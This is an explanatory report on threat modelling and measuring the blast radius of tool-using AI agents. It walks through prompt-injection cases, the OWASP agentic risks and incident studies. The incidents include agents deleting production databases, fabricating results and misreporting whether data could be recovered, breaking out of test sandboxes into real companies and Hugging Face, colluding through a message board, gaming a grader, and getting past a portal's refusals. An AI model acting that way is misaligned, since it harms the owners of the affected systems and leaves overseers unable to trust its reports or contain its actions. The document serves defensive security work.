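# Threat modelling for tool-using AI agents: blast radius, worst-case impact and agreement with requirements

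## What is a threat model for an agent that can act?

A threat model is a written analysis of how a system could cause harm or be harmed, and what its builders intend to do about it. The practice developed in software security, where Microsoft engineers were writing about it by 1999. Fifteen practitioners later wrote the Threat Modeling Manifesto, whose section *What is threat modeling?* defines the practice as analysing representations of a system to identify concerns about its security and privacy. Reviewers therefore work mostly from diagrams and descriptions, and any errors in these carry over into the analysis.

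### From text to side effect

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it chooses and calls tools and reads the results. A tool is a function, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or paying a bill, that an ordinary program runs when the model outputs a call to it. In *Every Component Passed Review*, the security architect Schneider reduces the loop to four steps (think, act, observe, repeat), which run until the agent reaches its goal or uses up a budget.

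Suppose a company connects an agent to its customer mailbox and its billing system. A customer writes that the company charged her twice. The program that runs the model gives it the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's email. The model first outputs a request to look up her account. The program runs the lookup, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This time the model outputs a request to refund her 40 dollars, and the program issues the refund. On the third run, the model writes a confirmation, which the program sends.

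In this sequence, the model only emits text, and the program acts on the billing system using credentials the company has supplied. If a chatbot without tools gives the wrong sum, someone reading it may notice the error, but if the agent puts that sum into a refund call, the money leaves the account. This is a side effect, meaning a change that a tool call makes outside the agent, such as sending an email or deleting a record. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) states that access to files, email, databases or terminals can convert failures of text generation into external side effects, and that a string that is harmless in an isolated chatbot may be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Errors can also carry forward, because each result in the loop feeds the next step. An agent that has just refunded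 the wrong customer may well go on to send that customer a confirmation.

### Four questions

Much of modern threat modelling consists of answering four questions. The wording below is from Shostack's *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). Shostack refined it over several years and defends almost every word.

1. *What are we working on?* People often change this to "What are we building?", and Shostack objects, because the variant draws a team into re-examining finished parts of the product, where changes cost most. For the refund agent the honest answer might be one new permission.
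2. *What can go wrong?* The phrasing is loose on purpose, so that an executive or a new developer can answer without knowing any security vocabulary.
3. *What are we going to do about it?* A team can reduce a risk, eliminate it by dropping or redesigning the feature, transfer it to somebody else, or accept it. "How do we fix it?" would hide three of those choices.
4. *Did we do a good job?* This began as a mechanical check: whether the team drew a diagram, found threats, filed tickets and closed them. The Threat Modeling Manifesto asks for a "good enough" job instead, which Shostack finds useful for beginners but too short-sighted as a long-term standard.

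The fourth question is harder to answer for an agent than for ordinary software. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so one passing test shows little. Microsoft's 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, tells teams to reason about ranges of likely behaviour, including rare and severe outcomes, instead of a single execution path as they once did.

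### What goes into the document

Microsoft advises starting with assets, meaning whatever the team wants to protect. These include customer data and credentials, as well as users' trust, the integrity of the instructions the model receives, and the integrity of the agent's actions and what follows from them. Listing assets also makes the team ask early on which actions the system should never take. Next come the actors, which include the agent itself and the people, outside services and other agents that send input or receive output. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) has reviewers write down what each agent can touch and which permissions it holds, then imagine the agent going wrong by itself and being turned against its own user by somebody else.

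A threat model is usually organised around a data-flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and other Microsoft security engineers, uses arrows for data in motion, parallel lines for stored data, circles for processes that handle data, rectangles for people and outside systems, and dotted lines for trust boundaries. Its rules of thumb include that data never appears from nowhere and that every data store needs a writer and a reader. The first draft of the article's sample diagram breaks the second rule, because sales figures flow into a database that nobody reads. The reader is in scope for security purposes, even though a designer might call it out of scope.

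A trust boundary is a line in the system where data or commands pass between parties or components trusted to different degrees. The refund agent has at least two, one between the mailbox and the text the model receives and another between the model's output and the billing system. Hernan and colleagues draw everything beyond such a line as an outside party, even the company's own software on a salesperson's laptop, because an attacker can bypass that software and send anything. Microsoft would put a boundary around the code that assembles an AI system's prompt, because assumptions about trust accumulate there unnoticed.

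Shostack (2026) argues in *PHANTOM-B* that agents do not need a new kind of diagram, because the existing symbols cover language models and the servers that supply them with tools. Schneider complains that a diagram showing no boundaries between an agent's inputs, planning, tools and memory is only "a component diagram with optimism". These views are compatible, because the notation is adequate but people use it badly. After a class that had discussed why trust boundaries matter, one of Shostack's students judged a machine-made diagram "pretty good" although it had none.

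Once the diagram is done, the team lists threats. A threat is a specific way that an attacker, a mistake or the agent's own behaviour could cause a named harm in this system, though usage varies and Hernan and colleagues admit that the term is open to interpretation. An entry such as "data leak" is too vague to act on because it leaves out which data could leak and how. The team then assigns each threat one or more safeguards, which are measures that prevent it, limit its damage or make the damage reversible. Examples include a spending cap inside the billing system and a one-day delay before refunds go out.

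Assumptions come last, and teams easily forget them. The sample diagram by Hernan and colleagues seems to place the collecting process and the database on one machine. If the database is on a remote machine, the data travelling to it is probably about as exposed as data arriving over the internet, and threats that looked minor need to be reassessed. For the refund agent, one assumption might be that only staff can edit the folder of refund policies the agent consults. If customers can upload files there too, much of the analysis no longer holds.

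### Attack trees

Some threats need several things to go wrong together. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, proposed a notation for them. The attacker's goal sits at the top, and the nodes beneath it are ways of reaching it. Nodes joined by OR are alternatives. Nodes joined by AND must all succeed: to overhear the combination of a safe, a thief has to listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say it aloud. A tree for the refund agent needs three nodes:

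```
GOAL: the agent pays a refund that the company does not owe
  AND
  ├─ a customer's email contains text that the model follows as an instruction
  └─ the billing tool pays refunds without a person's approval
```

The team marks each of the lower nodes possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR node is possible if any of its children is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. The cost of an OR node is that of its cheapest child, and the cost of an AND node is the sum of its children's costs. In this tree, the attacker can meet the first condition by sending one email. The company can still block the attacker's goal by removing the second condition, however easily the model is tricked. Requiring a person's approval mostly removes that condition, but a tired approver who clicks through every request restores it.

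### What agents change

The first condition in that tree is an instance of prompt injection, text placed in an agent's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the conversation, and indirect when it arrives through a document, a web page or a tool result. An indirect attack doesn't require access to the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it.

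His title refers to an older attack, in which somebody types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by writing the query so that the database never interprets the visitor's input as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, because it receives both as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the untrusted passages or training the model to give priority to its real instructions. David C doubts that such measures will ever fully solve the problem, and Shostack calls it "currently unsolvable". David C concludes that developers of an agent with tools should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. In this example, they have to treat an email from any stranger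 as a possible refund order.

Many agents save notes, summaries or user preferences and read them back later, so harm can carry over from one session to another. Schneider describes a summary written during one user's session on a Tuesday that becomes context for a different user on Friday. If the summary contains a planted instruction, the harm happens in a session where no attacker is present, and whoever investigates Friday's conversation will find nothing odd in what the user typed. Unintentional errors can persist in the same way. An agent that wrongly notes "refunds over 500 dollars need no receipt" may act on that note for weeks. The diagram should therefore show memory as a data store with its own boundary, and the reviewer has to ask who can write to it as well as who can read it.

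The remaining change is that the threat model now includes accidents, which security reviewers used to have a decent reason for leaving to others. Hernan and colleagues point out that a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of showing up at random might look irrelevant, but it matters once an attacker deliberately sets up the conditions that trigger it. Microsoft now tells teams to model accidental misuse as well. It notes that behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product with users around the world, which helps to explain the advice.

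The accidents that Microsoft goes on to describe are all mistakes by people. Users overestimate the system, apply its output outside the setting it was designed for, or accept wrong answers because the design makes errors hard to spot. The list omits an agent that deletes the wrong record on an ordinary request, although the same guidance counts the integrity of agent actions as an asset and recommends controls on the assumption that the model may misunderstand intent. The refund tree can cover this kind of error if its first condition becomes "the model misreads the refund policy". The second condition stays the same, and the company loses the same money. Human approval still helps, but a filter that scans emails for malicious text does not.

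### STRIDE, and chains of permitted steps

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, which Microsoft's *Threat modeling tool* explains: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (changing data without authorisation), repudiation (denying an action one took), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one shouldn't have). Reviewers traditionally check each element of the diagram against the kinds of threat that apply to it. All six apply to a process, and fewer apply to a data store or an outside party.

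Schneider argues from his own architecture reviews that this procedure misses what is distinctive about agents. He gives the example of an office assistant that passes a check of each part. Access to the mailbox is authenticated, retrieved documents are filtered, only authorised people can reach the model, and the tools are on an approved list. Yet a hostile email can influence what the assistant retrieves, change its plan and trigger an approved tool call that sends private data out of the company. The check misses this because each step is permitted and the harm comes from the sequence.

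Hernan and colleagues had already conceded something close to this in the 2006 article. They wrote that they could not show that individually safe parts stay safe in combination, and that threats often appear only when systems are joined. The usual reply is to apply STRIDE along the path. Schneider accepts this reply, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes enumerating threats at each trust boundary as ordinary practice. This works for the refund agent. When the email enters the prompt, the customer's text passes for the company's instruction, which is spoofing. When the output reaches the billing system, the customer is using a permission she doesn't have, which is elevation of privilege. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* identifies a different problem. Each part of a system is assumed to have a fixed role, but an agent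 acts as user, service and data pipeline at once.

The reply is right, but at every boundary the reviewer has to remember what outside text could already have changed at the previous one, and STRIDE's six categories don't prompt this. For example, tampering means changing data without authorisation, but an agent that saves a poisoned summary to memory is authorised to save summaries. An attack tree is one way to keep track of these changes. Shostack still applies STRIDE to the whole system, and adds a separate list of prompts for the language-model parts, including hallucination and over-reliance.

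### One row of the finished document

A team can record the result as a table with one row per threat and five columns. The first column gives the requirement, a statement in the product specification of what the agent must do or must never do. The second gives the threat that would break that requirement. The third gives the worst credible case, which is the most severe outcome the agent's actual permissions allow. This depends on the agent's blast radius, which is everything it could read, change or pass on with those permissions if it acted wrongly. The fourth gives the safeguard, and the fifth gives the verification case, a repeatable test, proof or inspection that shows whether the safeguard works against the threat.

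Practitioners call the risk that remains after all of this residual risk. Threat modelling guidance already allowed for it in 2006, when Hernan and colleagues told readers to repeat the process until they were comfortable with the remaining threats. Microsoft therefore overstates the contrast when it treats residual risk as an expected property of AI systems and says that traditional threat modelling assumes a team can mitigate risks completely. A team that accepts a residual risk should be able to point to the row that records the decision.

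| Requirement | Threat | Worst credible case | Safeguard | Verification case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | | | |

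## What goes wrong when agents act, and how much damage has it done?

To fill in the threat column of that table, a team needs to know how agents fail. Sorting failures by where they start helps, because two failures with the same result may need different safeguards.

### Four places where a failure can start

An outsider can attack an agent through indirect prompt injection. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a case modelled on EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker sends a company an email containing a hidden request to reply with the whole conversation and its earlier attachments. Later, an employee asks the assistant to summarise the thread. The assistant follows the hidden request and uses the employee's permissions to send the emails outside the company, even though the employee has not clicked on anything.

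A tool can also mislead the agent, either because someone has tampered with it or because it passes on text that an attacker wrote. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a tool for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The tool offers harmless functions, such as listing repositories, but an attacker gets it to return text that suggests further steps. The agent treats these steps as part of the procedure and carries them out with its own valid credentials. The company may lose data or a whole repository as a result. A team may well trust the tool's output because it approved the tool.

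Sometimes an agent makes a correctly formed call that does the wrong thing. Suppose the refund agent finds two customers named Maria Lopez and refunds the wrong one. The account exists, the amount is under the cap and the credentials are valid, so the refund passes the billing system's checks.

Finally, an agent can exceed its authority to finish its task. Suppose the billing system blocks a refund, and the agent finds an administrator's password in an old email and uses it to issue the refund anyway. Even if the company owes the customer the money, the agent has bypassed a limit the company set.

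### The OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit-led community that publishes free security guidance, and many security programmes use its top-ten lists as a baseline. On 9 December 2025, it published a list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, developed with more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). The table gives the ten entries, with descriptions based on the summaries in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. OWASP does not group the entries by source, and several would fit in more than one group.

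| Entry | What happens | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Injected text redirects the agent's goals or plans | Outsider's instructions |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs code that does unintended things | Outsider's instructions |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted notes or stored documents bias later actions | Outsider's instructions |
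| ASI09 Human–agent trust exploitation | Misplaced trust leads people to approve unsafe actions | Outsider's instructions |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, plugin or agent turns out to be compromised | Compromised or deceptive tool |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | Compromised or deceptive tool |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Mistaken but valid call |
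| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through several agents and systems | Mistaken but valid call |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with more authority than it should have | Exceeded scope |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent drifts from its purpose, or someone compromises it | Exceeded scope |

Mistakes get the least attention in this list. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, explains most of the entries in terms of an attacker. Even in his example of tool misuse, an attacker words a request so that the agent mistakes valid records for old ones and deletes them. The clearest exception is his example of a cascading failure, in which a monitoring agent misreads harmless network traffic as an attack, other agents accept the alert, and together they shut down the network.

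The evidence behind the entries also varies. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), the post that launched the list, says these are "not theoretical risks" and names an example for six of the ten. The example for unexpected code execution is a demonstration by the security firm Positive Security, in which a web page with crafted text led Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, to run the attacker's commands and break out of its container. Both this and the example for rogue agents are good reasons to take a threat seriously, but only the rogue-agent example, a deletion that a customer suffered, was a real loss.

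No general list can describe one company's deployment. The refund company can learn from ASI03 that its agent may hold too much authority, but not whether its billing key also closes accounts, whether staff could reopen a closed account, or whether somebody left a copy of the key in a shared folder. Microsoft similarly says that an agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve. Someone has to check what the design permits, and in the incidents below it often permitted more than the people in charge believed.

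### Two deleted databases

Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 have enough public detail to compare. This section compares what the agent could reach in each one, what it changed, whether anyone could undo the change, how long discovery took and which assumption proved false.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent, which builds and runs software for customers, deleted a live database used by Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the incident to 18 July. The agent could reach the live database as well as the development copy. It deleted the data during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and after Lemkin had repeatedly told it to make no changes. It also fabricated test results and claimed that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work.

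The claim about the rollback was false. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data, and LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces a post in which he wrote that the rollback had worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation already described the feature and mentioned database changes. Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July, the same day it happened, so he discovered it in less than a day.

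Lemkin wrongly assumed that an instruction would protect a database the agent still had permission to delete, and that he could trust the agent to tell him whether the data was recoverable. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", and Fortune reports that the company began to separate development and production databases automatically.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues class the incident under rogue agents, and the slides add, citing Masad, that the agent hid the deletion and lied about it. Lemkin was less sure, and Fortune reports that he thought the agent might have made up its answer or might not have known the options for recovery. The difference matters little to a threat model, because the agent's report was worthless as evidence either way. The deletion would also fit under tool misuse, so the categories fit particular events only loosely.

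A similar incident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses. The date is from the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, and the details are from Chandler (2026), *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system where developers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the production database at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

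The agent made the deletion with an API token, a password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. In a passage quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane wrote that the company would never have stored the token if it had known the token could delete production volumes. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that its token-creation flow did not make it obvious which one to pick.

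The request was valid, so Railway's API carried it out immediately. If a person had deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard, they would have had 48 hours to cancel. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. If the API had had that delay in April, the agent could still have made the same mistake with the same token, but PocketOS could have undone it.

Railway had restored PocketOS's data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), though early reports had made the damage look permanent. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* described the loss of months of data and a 30-hour outage, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reported that PocketOS was rebuilding what it could by hand. Abdelwahab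 explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Crane described the deletion publicly on 25 April, so discovery took a day at most.

### Tests that reached real systems

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can break into computers. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both ran such tests with reduced safeguards in environments they wrongly believed to be isolated.

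Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers six test runs that affected three organisations. In each run, Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the test environment, run by Anthropic's partner Irregular, was connected to the internet. Claude could therefore reach any public system with weak enough security.

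In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

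The registry's security systems removed the package, but nobody can make copied data secret again, and an organisation can only replace stolen credentials. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by 24 July, about three months after the earliest ones in April. The two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed nothing.

Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. The research model's behaviour supports that view, because it stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to excuse, because in all four runs it wrote in its reasoning that the system was real and carried on. Anthropic reports that in two of these runs the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, but Anthropic's closing analysis uses this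 to explain all four.

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, went much further. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that had no direct internet access but could fetch software through an internal service that did. They exploited flaws in this service to reach the internet. They also used it as a message board, although most of them were supposed to work alone. From 10 July they used exposed credentials and further flaws to get into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

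The agents were looking for answers to their test problems. Most had already got the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly expected the grader to check their method too. The break-in did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm, then continued after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The incident began with agents exceeding their scope, but by this point one agent's message was influencing another much as a prompt injection would.

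Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering in the company's public models. The company rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It could not undo the exposure of private data, some of which the agents had copied into a public dataset.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. A team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, about seven weeks before the alert. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks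 before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agents worked, and assumed it would hold even with a shared service inside it. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also says it improved its monitors with hindsight from this investigation, so the claim is weak evidence of how they would handle a different incident. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Readers depend mainly on OpenAI's own account for the missed signs in May and June.

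### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 another OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicines in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June, Australian time.

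The agent could read parts of the portal's program files and settings, a list of its files, and statistics the government had not published. OpenAI told the government that the agent had created one small test file and that a review had found no deleted data and no access to patient records. The government has since closed the portal and moved its data, and the information the agent obtained is now public, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, calling the impact "relatively minor".

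Even so, discovery was slow. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. The company did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, three months after the break-in.

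The mistake in this case was to assume that a refusal would end the attempt. The portal rejected some of the agent's requests, but the agent "found a way around those blocks", according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. An ordinary researcher who is refused gives up or writes to the agency. If an agent keeps trying, a refusal protects the data only if every other route to it is closed too. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, as Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports.

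### Why these incidents give no failure rate

The confirmed losses are limited: outages, days of repair work, exposed credentials and some private data. Both deleted databases were recovered. But Hugging Face was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer data when it published its account, and Anthropic had not yet reached one of the three organisations.

None of the five incidents began with an outsider's injected instruction, but that doesn't show that prompt injection is a smaller threat. Customers complain when a database disappears, but an assistant that forwards private emails may leave no visible damage to report. The five incidents are also well-documented cases from a few companies, so they are a poor sample of what agents do elsewhere.

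Nobody has published the number of failures or the number of runs for agents in general, so we can't calculate an overall failure rate. Anthropic comes closest, having found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But these were security tests in which the model was told to break into something, its usual safeguards were off, and internet access was possible. The refund company therefore can't use this rate to estimate how often its agent will pay the wrong customer.

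The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI found the Medicare access in a wider review after the same attack. If the agents had not attacked Hugging Face, both companies might still be unaware of the other break-ins.

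## How is an agent's blast radius measured?

The refund company can work out before launch how much a wrong action by its agent could affect, even though it can't predict how often the agent will go wrong. The extent depends on the agent's permissions, which the company can look up.

The term "blast radius" was borrowed from people who run large computer systems. Tianpan.co's *Agent Blast Radius* (2026) explains that they use it to mean how far a failure can spread. For example, a badly configured load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among servers, may take down a single service or every service behind it.

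*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) turns this idea into a formula for an AI that repairs such systems. Before the AI carries out a repair *a*, a simulator estimates which services *s* the repair would degrade:

```
B(a) = sum of w(s) × p(s | a)
```

Here w(s) is the service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the estimated chance that the repair degrades it. A service counts as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. The sum covers services within three links of the one under repair, because a pilot study found that more distant ones accounted for less than 2% of the damage. For example, a repair that is certain to degrade a service with weight 0.8 and has a one-in-four chance of degrading another with weight 0.4 has a score of (1 × 0.8) + (0.25 × 0.4) = 0.9.

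Counting failed services works for outages, but if a refund agent emails a customer's records to a stranger, every service keeps running and the score is zero. A count for agents has to include records, money and messages. It also has to start from permissions, because an agent that reasons badly might make any call its credentials allow, whereas a broken load balancer fails in a few familiar ways.

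### Counting reach before launch

The team starts by listing the agent's tools. The refund agent has four, which search the mailbox, send email, look up accounts and issue refunds. A tool's labels are a poor guide to what it does. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a supplier mark a tool as read-only or destructive. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that these labels are advisory under the standard, so somebody has to read the tool's code or try it on a test copy.

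Next, the team finds the credential behind each tool. tianpan.co's *The Pre-Launch Blast Radius Inventory* (2026) recommends recording who owns the credential, which other systems it gives access to, where the audit log is and how long a call stays reversible. The team that built the agent rarely has this information, because it is held by the people who run the billing system or the mail server.

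The team then lists everything each credential can reach, including what no task needs. Intended permissions are those the designers meant the agent to use, while effective permissions are whatever the connected systems would let it do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) derives blast radius from effective capabilities and adds that a warning in the prompt removes none of them. PocketOS intended its token for web domains, but the token's effective permissions included deleting the production database.

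For the refund agent, the list might look like this. The details are invented.

| Tool | Credential | What the task needs | What else the credential reaches | Can anyone undo the worst action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up account | Billing key | One customer's charges | All 30,000 customers' records | No, once the data leaves the company |
| Issue refund | Billing key | Refunds up to 200 dollars | Refunds of any size, closing accounts | Partly, if staff notice in time |
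| Search mailbox | Mailbox login | Emails about billing | Every email, including password resets | No, once the data leaves the company |
| Send email | Mailbox login | Replies to the customer who wrote | Any address | No |

The mailbox row shows why one pass isn't enough. Password-reset emails can open other accounts, so the team has to add those accounts to the list and check what they give access to. The team repeats this until a pass finds nothing new.

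*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) compares an agent's unused permissions to a borrower's undrawn credit. When a bank estimates how much a borrower will owe at default, it includes money the borrower could still draw. Similarly, the paper applies a conversion factor to an agent's unused permissions to estimate how much of them would become real exposure under attack. This may help estimate average exposure, but for a worst case, the team should count each unused permission in full unless something outside the agent blocks it.

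The team also has to check combinations of steps, because steps that are each permitted can together cause a leak. The refund agent's four tools make only six pairs, so a reviewer can check each one. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) covers longer ordered sequences as well as pairs, since an attacker can spread a leak over several steps. The number of sequences grows quickly, so a team will probably have to check only those that end in an outgoing message, a payment or a deletion.

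The remaining columns of a full inventory cover what happens after a tool call. For example, a refund may trigger an accounting entry and an automatic email. Schneider writes that blast radius "now has a time axis", because saved notes extend the agent's reach into later sessions.

Speed matters because it determines how much the agent can do before anyone stops it. If an agent can issue four 200-dollar refunds a minute, a fault can cost 48,000 dollars between hourly ledger checks, or about 1.15 million dollars between daily ones. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) reports a similar result from simulations of agents that share tools from several vendors, where the blast radius depended mainly on how quickly information about a faulty tool spread, and much less on how far the fault cascaded. Calls per minute can still understate the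 danger. Deletion commands often take the form "delete everything that matches X", according to sysdesign-wiki's *destructive automation blast radius*, so one wrong condition can wipe out a whole system in a single call.

More steps between reviews also make a harmful action more likely. The financial-stability paper gives the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where *h* is the small chance that any one step is harmful. The paper claims that doubling *T* more than doubles this chance when *h* is small, but its formula gives slightly less than double. With *h* at 0.1%, the chance is 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200. The formula also assumes that every step carries the same independent risk, which is doubtful in a loop where one mistake can lead to another.

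The last thing to measure is recoverability, which the same paper defines as the chance of detecting the harm multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If staff notice 90% of wrong refunds and get back 80% of those, recoverability is 0.72, and the company loses the other 28%. A backup counts only if the agent can't reach it. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the primary data and the recovery data were stored in the same reachable area.

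### Tools with no natural edge

This procedure works best for a tool that does one thing. A refund tool reaches only the billing system, but a tool that controls a web browser reaches every site where the browser is logged in and every site where the agent could open an account.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly available MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into perception tools (which read data), reasoning tools (which analyse it) and action tools (which change something outside the agent). It also labelled each tool narrow-purpose if it works in a constrained setting, such as one company's interface, or general-purpose if it works in an open one, such as the web.

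| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| General-purpose (any of the above) | 14.3% | 45.4% |

The action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, and the general-purpose share rose from 41% to 50%. The two categories overlap, since 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers (the packages that supply tools) involved a capability to act. Payment tools are still a small group, but the number of servers offering them grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

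Stein argues that narrow tools are easier to govern, because a tool that transfers cryptocurrency has a clear risk profile, while a browser can download either a necessary file or malware through the same function. A company can approve or block the transfer tool once but would have to review each browser call, which Stein expects to become arduous as these tools spread.

Downloads measure installations, and nobody knows how often agents then call the tools. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download data, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. The sample omits private tools and the ready-made connectors inside chatbots, so it leans towards software developers. Human reviewers agreed reasonably well with the model's labels for perception, reasoning and action, but only 72% of the time on whether a tool was general-purpose or narrow. The growth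 in action tools is therefore better established than the exact share of general-purpose ones.

A team can still limit a browser or a command line, but the limit has to come from the tool's environment. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes nested layers, from a sandbox around the process, through restrictions on files and network access, to rate limits and a spending cap. The blast radius is then whatever the layers allow. Tighter layers also reduce what the agent can do. In the inventory, the browser's row should list the sites and accounts that the network rules permit, or "anything on the internet" if there are no such rules.

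### When several agents share memory and files

Companies often divide work among agents that may each have modest permissions. Schneider describes a customer-service system in which a triage agent talks to customers and a transaction agent moves money. The triage agent can't issue a refund, but it can send the transaction agent an ordinary message asking for one. An inventory that treats each agent separately will miss this indirect route to a refund.

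Muruaga shows how to keep authority from growing as agents delegate. Each agent that receives a task gets only the permissions that its parent has and its own role allows. Any budget its parent has already used also counts as used for that agent. Muruaga proves that under these rules no agent's blast radius can exceed its parent's. If an attacker takes over an agent deep in the chain, that agent's permissions and remaining budget limit the damage.

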